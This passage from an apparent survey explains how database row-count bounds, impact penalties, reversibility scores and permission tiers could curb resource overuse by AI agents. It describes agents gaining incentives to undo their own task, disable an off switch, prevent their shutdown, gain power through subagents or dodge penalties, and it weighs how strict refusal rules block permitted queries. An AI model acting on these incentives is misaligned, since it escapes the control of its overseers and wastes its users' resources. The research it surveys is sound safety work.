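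Another approach is to calculate upper and lower bounds on the number of rows. *How Out-of-Bounds Are Your Cardinality Estimates?* (Stoian, Bang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to a shop. Suppose three customers have placed 1, 1 and 2 orders and, in some order, made 1, 2 and 3 complaints. A query pairs each order with every complaint from the same customer. The database has both lists of numbers but doesn't record which customer each number belongs to.

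The result is largest if the customer with the most orders also made the most complaints, which gives 1×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 = 9 rows. It is smallest if that customer made the fewest complaints, which gives 1×3 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 7 rows, so the true number must be between 7 and 9.

Storing every customer's count would take too much space for a large table, so the methods store a few summaries instead. One is the square root of the sum of the squared counts, here √6 for orders and √14 for complaints. The number of rows can't exceed the product of the two, √6 × √14 ≈ 9.2, so it is at most 9. Stoian, Camacho-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Cardinality Lower Bounds*, use a less familiar inequality for the other direction. If every count is at least 1, and the largest counts in the two tables are M and N, then

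rows ≥ 2 × √6 × √14 / (√(MN) + 1/√(MN)).

With M = 2 and N = 3, this gives about 6.4, so there are at least 7 rows. Here the summaries give the same range as the full lists, but in general they give a wider one.

Zhang and colleagues' LpBound calculates upper limits in this way, using several such summaries for each column. In their tests, each estimate took about half a millisecond, and the method needed a few megabytes of storage. The guarantee holds only while the summaries match the data, so a query on a table that has grown since the summaries were last updated can exceed the limit.

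Methods for calculating lower limits on row counts are newer. Stoian and colleagues developed xBound, which calculates such limits, to protect Microsoft's Fabric Data Warehouse from extreme underestimates. Fabric uses row estimates to decide how many processors to give each stage of a query. In February 2026, more than 99% of stages got enough, but one in 10,000 needed over 70 times the processor capacity it received. Extreme underestimates made up 0.05% of the total but caused 95% of the shortfall.

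xBound raises any estimate that is below the guaranteed minimum. In a test with data from a question-and-answer website, it corrected 23.6% of Fabric's underestimates, and one query ran 20 times faster as a result. Many others didn't speed up, because they already had enough processors. The method covered only 89 of the 146 test queries, since it can't yet handle joins that use different columns for different tables. Applying both upper and lower limits to Fabric's estimates on the same benchmark reduced the median q-error from 16.8 to 8.8, so a typical estimate was still wrong by almost a factor of nine.

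### The price of refusing by an upper limit

The safest rule for an agent would be to refuse every query whose guaranteed maximum exceeds a set number of rows. If the maximum covers each step of the query and the summaries are up to date, no query the agent runs can produce more rows than the shop allows. In the terms used for auto mode, the false negative rate would be zero, at least for row counts. None of these papers tests such a rule, but its main drawback is obvious.

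A guaranteed maximum has to allow for the worst arrangement of the data, which is rarely the actual one. Leis and colleagues note that ordinary estimates are often closer to the true number. Suppose the shop sets a limit of 10 million rows, and the guaranteed maximum for queries that join five tables is typically 100 times the true number. The rule then refuses most five-table queries that produce more than 100,000 rows, even though the limit is 10 million. The shop could raise the limit to a billion rows to let through most five-table queries that produce up to 10 million, but it would then be guaranteed only that no query produces more than a billion.

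Zhang and colleagues found that the overestimates grow with the number of tables. The rule would therefore be strictest on complicated queries, which an agent often needs to investigate something like a wrong sales figure.

Using both limits would reduce unnecessary refusals. The shop could run a query if its guaranteed maximum is below 10 million rows and refuse it if its guaranteed minimum is above 10 million. Otherwise, it could ask a human, or run the query at low priority with a short timeout. How well this works depends on how many queries fall into this third group. For queries that xBound doesn't cover, the minimum is effectively zero, so every one with a maximum above 10 million would need a human or a timeout.

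Even an exact row count would not give the running time, which also depends on the other queries running at the time.

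## Measures of side effects and impact

Impact measures are the alternative to cost estimates. Alignment researchers devised them for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. These researchers worried mostly about agents that break things or become too powerful, not about agents that overload a database, so whether an impact measure detects overuse of resources depends on what the designer chooses to measure.

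### Penalising change in general

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer could penalize it for breaking the vase, but it might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance.

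"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a "budget" of impact. The paper argues that people's surroundings may already reflect their preferences, so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. One penalty could also serve many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

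Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from a more extreme worry, that a very powerful AI with the goal of filtering spam might shut down the whole internet. They propose the objective

U = u − μR,

where u is the AI's success at its task, R is its impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an even greater success.

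To calculate R, they compare the world with the AI switched on to the world in which it never came on. Two such worlds never match atom for atom, so the comparison uses a long list of variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

where X means that the AI came on, V is one possible combination of values for all the variables, and the maximum is over all such combinations. Suppose the online shop uses a single variable, whether the checkout responds within two seconds at noon. If the probability is 95% without the agent and 60% with it, R is 0.35.

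Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity consumption from their measure because turning the AI on is enough to change it. They would allow a whole county's consumption as a variable if the AI's share is likely to be lost in the noise. The measure therefore omits what a meter on the agent would record, but it can include delays to other people, as in the checkout example.

The delay counts only if the AI expects it, because the AI estimates these probabilities itself. If it gives a stall a one-in-a-thousand chance, the stall adds about 0.001 to R. Armstrong and Levinstein designed the measure this way because an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter might happen to swing a very close election, and they don't want that to count as a high impact. But a query whose effects the AI badly underestimates would also escape the penalty.

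### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate an impact penalty into two choices. The first is the baseline, which is the state of the world to compare with the actual one. The second is the deviation, which is a way of measuring how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′),

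where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β is a weight.

The weight β allows the agent to make changes that the task requires. If breaking a vase and breaking some eggs each have a deviation of 0.5 and β is 10, each lowers the agent's score by 5 points. The agent will walk around the vase if walking through it would save only one point, but it will still break the eggs if making an omelette earns 50 points.

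Three baselines are common, and each can give the agent a bad incentive:

| Baseline | State for comparison | Possible bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Prevent other people's changes |
| Inaction | The world now, had the agent never acted | Undo the task's good effects |
| Stepwise inaction | The world now, had the agent skipped only its latest action | Leave earlier actions to run their course |

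Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. When a dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry customer eats it, and the agent can't reverse this. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a deviation, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. An agent at the online shop could have a similar incentive to block customers' orders, because every order changes the stock.

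The inaction baseline solves this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. Once the agent has collected its reward, the intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, where the vase breaks, so the agent has an incentive to put it back on the belt. Similarly, the shop's agent might correct the date in the report's script and then restore the wrong date.

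*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by moving it back. To include delayed effects, the software compares two simulations in which the agent does nothing further, one with the action and one without it.

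A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent a delayed harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to leave the house to go shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent has no incentive to close the door.

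Rented servers create the same problem. Suppose an agent rents a server at $5 an hour, finishes with it after an hour and forgets to shut it down. Doing nothing now leaves the server running, so the bill grows equally in the actual world and the stepwise baseline, and the penalty for each further hour is zero. The inaction baseline contains no server, so the bill counts as a growing deviation and the agent has a reason to stop it. A database lock creates a similar problem, because an agent that does nothing while holding one keeps everyone else waiting.

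Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise inaction baseline is satisfactory. Closing the door is good because it undoes a step taken to complete the task, whereas putting the vase back on the belt is bad because it undoes the task's result. The inaction baseline encourages both actions, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. They suggest identifying which changes result from reaching the goal and protecting only those from being undone, but this requires a causal model of the environment.

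### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation depends on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since the agent can't get back in either case. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent has cut itself off from:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

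Here N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the undiscounted version, when each action has only one possible outcome, R is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 if it can't. Because of the maximum, states that have become easier to reach don't offset those that have become harder to reach.

In a small example, an agent can stand on the left or the right and a vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. The agent starts on the left with the vase whole and then breaks it.

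| State x | R from the baseline | R after breaking the vase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The penalty for walking to the right would be zero, because the agent can walk back.

In the discounted version, R is γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps needed to reach the state and γ is slightly below 1. Nearby states therefore count as easier to reach than distant ones. With γ = 0.9, and assuming the agent can break the vase in one step from either side, the penalty is 0.475 for breaking it and about 0.05 for walking to the right.

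The penalty grows with the damage, but more and more slowly. If there are many vases, each one the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach. The penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten, so an agent that has broken ten has almost no reason to spare the eleventh. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which could change this pattern.

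### Heavy reads, money and quotas

Suppose the shop's agent runs the query that reads 200 million rows. The query leaves the tables and files unchanged. The agent can still reach every state it could have reached without the query, so the undiscounted penalty is zero whether the query takes a second or an hour. The processor time the query used would be gone in the baseline too, because nobody can save idle processor time for later.

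The result changes if the state includes the shop's customers. If one of them gave up during the stall and bought elsewhere, the agent can't recover that sale, so the penalty is above zero. But to calculate the penalty beforehand, the software would first have to estimate how long the query will run and how many customers will leave.

Discounting can register the delay itself, but only if a longer delay counts as more steps. A designer might instead treat each tool call as one step, however long it takes. If each step is a minute and the query ties up the database for 20 minutes, a state that requires the database might be 21 steps away instead of one. With γ = 0.99, its reachability falls from 0.99 to about 0.81. The loss disappears when the query ends. It would also be much smaller if the agent could cancel the query, because reachability is based on the quickest route available, whether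 or not the agent takes it.

Spending money, by contrast, can permanently rule out states. Suppose the state includes a balance of 0 to 10 units and the agent can spend money but not earn it. With 10 units, it can reach all 11 balances. After spending 3, it can no longer reach 8, 9 or 10, so the penalty is 3/11, or about 0.27. If the state doesn't include the balance, the penalty is zero. It is also zero if the state shows only whether the account is overdrawn, since 10 and 7 are both above zero.

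The penalty depends on the share of the balance that the agent spends. If the state records whole dollars, dev112's OpenAI bill of about $812 would score 0.81 on an account that started with $1,000, but less than 0.001 on one that started with $1 million. A charge billed at the end of the month would affect the penalty when the agent incurs it only if the state includes debts.

Quotas that reset are treated more like processor time. An agent that uses up a week's quota on Monday can reach every state again the following week, so the undiscounted penalty is zero, even though its user may lose several days of work.

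Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for any reward the agent would have to give up on the way. Suppose an agent deletes a database table and can restore it only by paying a recovery firm $5,000. If the agent can place the order in one step, the restored table counts as one step away, unless the state also includes the account balance.

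When several agents share a resource, a penalty measured against the inaction baseline can be zero for every agent, even if together they use up the resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that draw on a shared credit for a paid service, which no single agent has an incentive to conserve. Suppose 12 agents each use up to 100 units of a 1,000-unit credit. If any one agent had done nothing, the other 11 would still have used all of it. The credit ends at zero either way, so each agent's penalty at that point is zero.

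### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. The designer chooses a set of extra goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent could earn for goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The agent's overall reward is

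R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task, λ is a weight and Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Relative reachability is roughly a special case with one goal for each state and a penalty only for losses.

This measure can account for time use. Turner and colleagues give the example that reading their paper leaves less time for learning woodworking. A query that delays the checkout can also reduce how well the agent could achieve another goal, but the measure includes that reduction only if the goal is in the set.

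Suppose the shop chooses two extra goals: keeping its records intact and completing as many purchases as possible in the next hour. The noon query doesn't affect the records, so the first goal's value stays at 10. But the query lowers the second goal's value from 10 to 6. The penalty is 4, or 0.2 after dividing by the scale of 20. With only the first goal, the penalty would be zero.

Turner and colleagues generated their extra goals by giving each state a random score. With random goals, the designer doesn't have to think of the customers' interests, but a slow checkout can't affect the scores if the state description leaves out the checkout.

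The timing of the comparison also matters. Qᵢ assumes that the agent pursues goal i from the next step on, so a query that the agent could cancel would hardly lower the value of completing purchases. To deal with such cases, Turner and colleagues can have the agent do nothing for several steps before comparing what it could achieve. But a short query may have ended by then, in which case the comparison leaves out the delay it caused.

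Choosing the goals also means judging which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized according to the mass of its waste. This penalty could favor a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. A penalty on processor hours would have a similar flaw, because it would count an hour at three in the morning the same as an hour at noon.

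### Future tasks

The future-tasks approach begins with a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. It gives the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state from which it could complete a randomly chosen next task. In a world without chance events, the bonus at the end of the current task is

β × Σ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ),

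where F(i) is the probability of task i, nᵢ is the number of steps that task would take from the state the agent has left behind, and n′ᵢ is the number it would take from the baseline. The maximum ensures that the agent earns nothing extra for making a task easier than it would have been by default. It therefore has no incentive to save the sushi for a later task.

In such a world, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose a task would take 3 steps from the baseline but 5 steps after the agent's work, and γ is 0.9. The bonus is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the penalty under relative reachability is 0.9³ − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.14. They add up to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, which doesn't depend on what the agent did, so a larger bonus always means a smaller penalty.

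The approach mainly adds a firmer theory. Krakovna and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some course of action earns more than the baseline does. They prove that their bonus never creates such an incentive in a world without chance events. They also run the baseline from the start of the task, so the agent in their shopping example has a reason to close the door.

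The timing of the bonus matters for resources. The bonus has full weight at the end of the task but a weight of only 1 − γ at each earlier step, or 1% if γ is 0.99. Money the agent has spent is still missing when the next task begins, so the score can reflect it, but a heavy query that ended before then barely affects the score.

### What other people can still achieve

Reachability, attainable utility and future tasks all measure what the agent itself could do, whereas *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) measures what other people or agents could do after the agent has finished. Of these proposals, it comes closest to measuring the harm from overconsumption, since much of that harm falls on people other than the agent's user.

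In the version that penalises only losses, the agent receives an extra reward at the end of its task, in addition to its ordinary reward:

α × Σ P(V) × min(V(s), V(s₀)).

V(s) is the total reward that someone else can expect from the final state s, and V(s₀) is what they could have expected from the starting state. P(V) is the probability that V correctly describes what they want and can do, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to that person's reward. Because the agent's reward uses the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off.

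Suppose the shop's agent finishes its report but leaves a lock on the orders table, which will delay a colleague's job by half an hour. If this lowers the colleague's expected reward from 100 to 70 and α is 1, the agent loses 30 points, even if it will never need the table again.

Another version leaves out the minimum, so the agent also gains by helping. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a simulated kitchen, where a tall agent uses the salt before a shorter agent arrives to cook. If the tall agent ignores the future, it doesn't put the salt back and the shorter agent can't finish. If it considers only what it could do itself, as in the future-tasks approach, it may put the salt on the top shelf, and the shorter agent needs one extra step. If it considers the shorter agent's abilities, it puts the salt within reach and causes no delay.

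An agent can give too much weight to others. In another simulation, two agents each had to make a box, one after the other, in a factory with only one key. With α at zero, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not make its box. With a small α, the first agent returned the key at little loss to itself. With a large α, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent, and lost more by doing so than the second agent gained.

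The main limitation for a shared database is that the measure covers only what others do after the first agent has finished. A lock, a full disk or an empty account would still affect them, but a query that stalled the checkout from noon to 12:20 would not. To include that delay, the measure would have to count customers' losses while the agent is working.

For a simple queue, the queueing formula gives the total delay that one extra query causes other users. Economists call this kind of harm to other people a negative externality. Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

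A penalty applied only at the end can also give an agent a reason never to finish, and so to keep consuming resources. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the version without the minimum avoids this if every step has a negative reward, future rewards count as much as present ones, and the agent has some sure way to finish. The total reward of an endless run is then negative infinity, which is worse than the finite total the agent can expect from a run that is sure to finish.

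### Reversibility scores for tool calls

Researchers have recently applied related ideas to the tool calls of language model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that work on these agents has addressed the effects of their actions mostly during evaluation. Two systems from autumn 2026 instead check whether a tool call is reversible before running it.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a series of steps that would reverse the call and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, and a partial one, such as a cancellation with a fee, scores less. The series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks the call if that score is below 0.8. For example, if the steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, the series scores 0.7 and the call doesn't run.

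POLAR has a category for calls that irreversibly consume something, and these calls always score 0. The category names the tool and what it consumes but not the amount, so using up a $5 voucher and a $5,000 one would receive the same score. POLAR also scores only tools that change something, so a heavy read, which needs no reversal, would run without a score.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, from those with nothing to undo to those that nobody can undo. They placed 333 of 536 tools (62%) in the class with nothing to undo. By default, their software asks for approval for calls in the three classes that are hardest to undo and leaves the other two to the permission system's existing rules. A read that uses a lot of resources would therefore face the same type-based rules as before. They don't present reversibility as a replacement for other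 limits, and they warn that even when someone can repair an action's effects, the action may use up time or do serious harm first.

### Gaining resources and wasting them

A company that pays for computing power may be alarmed by an agent that acquires more of it or by one that wastes it, but an impact measure may penalise only one of these agents. Amodei and colleagues distinguish having an impact from being in a position to have one. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intends to use the water there.

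Empowerment is one measure of an agent's potential to affect its environment. It is high when the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a way to estimate it from text records of what an agent did. However, empowerment is a poor guide to the size of an effect. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a button that cuts off power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because it can only press the button or not press it.

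Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in an agent's ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent can achieve more if it prevents its own shutdown, so penalising only losses would not discourage it from doing so. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the measure therefore also discourages an agent from amassing power.

Suppose one agent gains access to 200 idle servers and never uses them. If this raises the value of some extra goal from 10 to 25, the penalty is 15 before scaling, although the company has lost nothing. A second agent already has access to 200 servers, which cost $5 an hour each, and runs a pointless calculation on them for an hour. The company loses $1,000, but the agent can still achieve everything afterward that it could have achieved otherwise, so the penalty is zero unless one of the extra goals depends on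 the money.

Renting new servers uses up money but adds computing power. Suppose the rental lowers the value of a goal that needs money by 3 and raises the value of a goal that needs computing power by 5. Attainable utility preservation adds the two changes and gives a penalty of 8, while relative reachability would count only the lost money. Either measure could therefore have penalized the agent that ran up the $6,531 Amazon bill, if the designer had included the account balance.

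According to Naiff and Goel's review, an agent can also get around a limit on its own power by creating a second agent, because the second agent's abilities don't count as the first one's. Delegating doesn't avoid a penalty on losses, though. If the second agent spends the first one's money, the first can no longer do what that money would have allowed, so the penalty still applies.

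## How well impact measures have picked out real damage

Most tests of impact measures measure whether an agent does less damage when it is trained with the impact measure as a penalty. A permission system needs a number that is high for damaging actions and low for harmless ones, and a penalty can reduce damage without providing that. Suppose a penalty subtracts five points for every action except waiting. An agent trained with it will do less and so break less, even though the penalty is the same for deleting a database as for opening a file.

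### Grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in grid worlds, where a simulated agent moves between squares on a small board. They compared relative reachability and attainable utility with plain unreachability, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score hidden from the agent ranged from 0 for the damaging behaviour to 1 for the best safe behaviour.

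| World | What counted as damage | Score without a penalty | Penalties that led to the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking a customer's dish off the belt | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility, with the starting state as baseline |
| Vase | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | 0.98 | Several with the inaction baseline, including discounted relative reachability |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner, where it sticks | 0 | Unreachability, with every baseline |

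Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds when used with the stepwise inaction baseline. But the box world is the only one where a penalty prevented damage that the agent would otherwise have done every time. In the other two, an agent with no penalty already behaved well most of the time, so those tests mainly show which penalties themselves lead to damage.

In a fourth world, the agent could disable an off switch. Relative reachability and attainable utility, used with the inaction baseline, stopped it from doing so when they penalised every change, but not when they penalised only losses.

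The researchers also had two advantages a company would lack. They used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. They also tried eight weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score, which they could calculate only because they knew what counted as damage.

The first tests of attainable utility, in 2019, used similar worlds, each with a few dozen states and one possible side effect. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the agents avoided the side effects even when the extra goals were random and nobody had specified what counted as a side effect.

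The damage in Krakovna and colleagues' worlds was always a misplaced or broken object or a disabled switch, never lost money, delay or overuse of a shared resource. The agent lost a point for each step in the box world, but that penalty was part of its task reward.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red ones, then leaves through an exit. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the damage score measures how much the agent disturbs them.

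To score an agent, the software runs each level with and without it and averages the positions of the green cells over 1,000 later time steps. It then calculates how far the cells in one arrangement would have to move to match the other. Shifting a pattern slightly therefore counts for less than destroying it. The benchmark has 100 fixed levels of each type.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels where nothing moved by itself, a moderate weight gave the best compromise, but the agents still did a lot of damage. With heavier weights, they tended to do nothing. On levels with spawners, which create new cells at random, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners. In a navigation test, even a mild penalty almost stopped agents from finding the exit, without making them any safer.

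Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility to SafeLife. The original method used many random goals, which was impractical in SafeLife because its levels have billions of possible states. Turner and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to compress the agent's view of the game into a single number, and used that number as the reward for one extra goal. The penalty was the change in how much of this reward the agent could earn.

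| Task | Side effects compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

One number with no obvious meaning worked surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once, so the damage can be detected using almost any goal. The simple penalty on changed cells led to even fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, but it reduced reward more. Agents with this penalty usually earned no reward near spawners.

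SafeLife's damage score leaves out time and computing power. In the third task, agents with the attainable-utility penalty took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for agents without it. If each step had been a paid request, the agents with the penalty would have cost about 65% more to run, even though they did less damage by SafeLife's measure.

### Better behaviour without better prediction

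Both SafeLife papers score whole episodes. Testing whether a penalty predicts damage would require comparing the penalty for each action with the damage that action did, then calculating false negative and false positive rates like those Anthropic reported for auto mode. The 2020 paper remarks only that the simple penalty correlates strongly with the damage score in levels without spawners, as expected, since both measure changes to cells.

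Agents can also do less damage for reasons unrelated to prediction. When Turner and colleagues raised the weight on their penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving and so disturbed nothing. At lower weights, agents with the penalty sometimes learned the task faster than those without it, and the researchers suspect that the penalty was also guiding their learning. The agents were evaluated on the same levels they were trained on, so the results are weak evidence of how they would behave on unfamiliar ones.

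### Objections and replies

Naiff and Goel doubt that impact measures will work well outside such simulations, as do Lindner and colleagues. One objection is that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. If an agent driving a car on a motorway stops acting, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a measure using this baseline would not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest using a safer default, such as following the road, but a safe default is hard to define for tasks in general.

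The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own work. One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent while the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore later harm. Such a reward would also give the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and some tasks have no clear finished state to reward.

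Impact measures also have trouble in environments where tiny actions have large later effects, as with the weather. Every action then gets a large penalty, and the agent does nothing. Reducing the penalty's weight lets the agent act but may also allow serious damage. Better prediction makes the problem worse because the agent foresees more of the irrelevant changes. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing only coarse variables, but Lindner and colleagues note that small disturbances can eventually change those too.

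A shared database is similarly sensitive, because a light query that changes the order in which other queries run can alter many people's waiting times.

Someone also has to decide which changes matter. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose work slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be a trivial change by comparison. A designer can exclude orbits, but impact measures originally appealed because nobody would have to list what matters. The SafeLife results partly answer this objection, because a goal that nobody had chosen by hand was enough there. However, breaking a pattern in SafeLife also changes what the agent can achieve, and slowing down a checkout may not.

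Designers of impact measures must choose how far ahead to look for delayed effects. The 2019 version of attainable utility compares the two simulated futures at one later moment and misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight. Naiff and Goel suggest judging a whole plan over a fixed period, which would encourage an agent to clean up after itself within that period. But if the period is a day, a server that the agent leaves running overnight counts towards the penalty only for the hours before the period ends.

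The last objection is the amount of computing required. Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure isn't practical beyond grid worlds because it needs the reachability of every state from every other, which for a billion states means 10^18 pairs. They propose using a sample of representative states instead. Turner and colleagues reduce the computing by using a single goal, but learning what the agent could achieve for that goal still took a million training steps. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing measures need a full view of the environment's state, which an agent in an open-ended environment doesn't have.

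### Severity tiers for language-model agents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a calculation of relative reachability or attainable utility for a language-model agent working in a real system. The closest attempt is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but use scores from overseers, such as smaller models, in place of what the agent could still achieve. They report fewer violations in modified coding tasks and text-based games.

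Most recent work uses rougher judgements of how severe an action is and whether anyone can undo it. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measure how many unnecessary actions a permission system would allow. They take 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work from an existing benchmark, generate thousands of tool calls that the tasks don't need, and ask the permission system about each one. Every call has a weight:

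| Tier | Kind of call | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Needed for the task | 0 |
| H1 | Reversible read or draft affecting only the user | 1 |
| H2 | Reversible action affecting someone else | 3 |
| H3 | Irreversible action affecting only the user | 9 |
| H4 | Irreversible action affecting someone else or moving money | 27 |

The system's score, called leakage, is the total weight of the unneeded calls it allows divided by the total weight of all the unneeded calls. Suppose there are ten unneeded reads with a combined weight of 10 and one unneeded payment with a weight of 27. A system that allows only the reads scores 10/37, or 0.27, while one that allows only the payment scores 27/37, or 0.73.

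Sharma and colleagues cite relative reachability as evidence that researchers can measure how far an effect reaches, but assign their tiers by rule. The tiers don't depend on how much a call consumes. An unneeded read of the user's own data has a weight of 1 whether it covers one row or 200 million. A payment of 0.01 to a stranger's account is an H4 call, with a weight of 27. The query that stalls the shop's checkout has a weight of 0 if the task needs it.

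The choice of weights affects the scores more than the rankings. Auto mode's leakage was 0.30 with the standard weights and 0.54 when all unneeded calls counted equally, so much of what it let through was in the low tiers. Its score covers only the calls that its agent could be made to issue. Across five alternative sets of weights, the permission systems' rank correlation with their original order ranged from 0.67 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The comparison between systems is therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights, but these results aren't evidence that a call with a weight of 27 causes 27 times the loss of a call with a weight of 1.

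Ajar's tiers follow fixed rules, but many evaluations ask a language model to rate severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) compared such ratings with those of a fixed program and found a blind spot at the highest level, where an agent sends data out and then deletes it. The sample contained few actions at that level. The paper notes that whether an action can be reversed depends on the environment. For example, adding text to a file is irreversible on a drive that keeps no earlier versions.

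### Does reversibility predict harm?

Waghmare and Sufi come closer to testing whether an impact measure predicts damage. They applied their reversibility classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their software would have stopped that action for approval in all 29, whereas a rule that only distinguished reads from writes would have stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the software added nine requests for approval.

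That is a clear improvement over sorting by read and write, though with only 29 cases the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The classes are less certain, because an AI-assisted reviewer approved ratings for 148 tools and only 75 of those ratings matched the researchers' registry. The test also concerned attacks, so it doesn't show whether the classes identify permitted actions that use too many resources.

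The evidence for POLAR, which blocks calls that the agent couldn't easily reverse, is mainly about how well agents do their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but the strongest model's reward there fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Kang and colleagues warn that reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm. The gains could also come from blocking more calls in general, whether or not they were easy to reverse.

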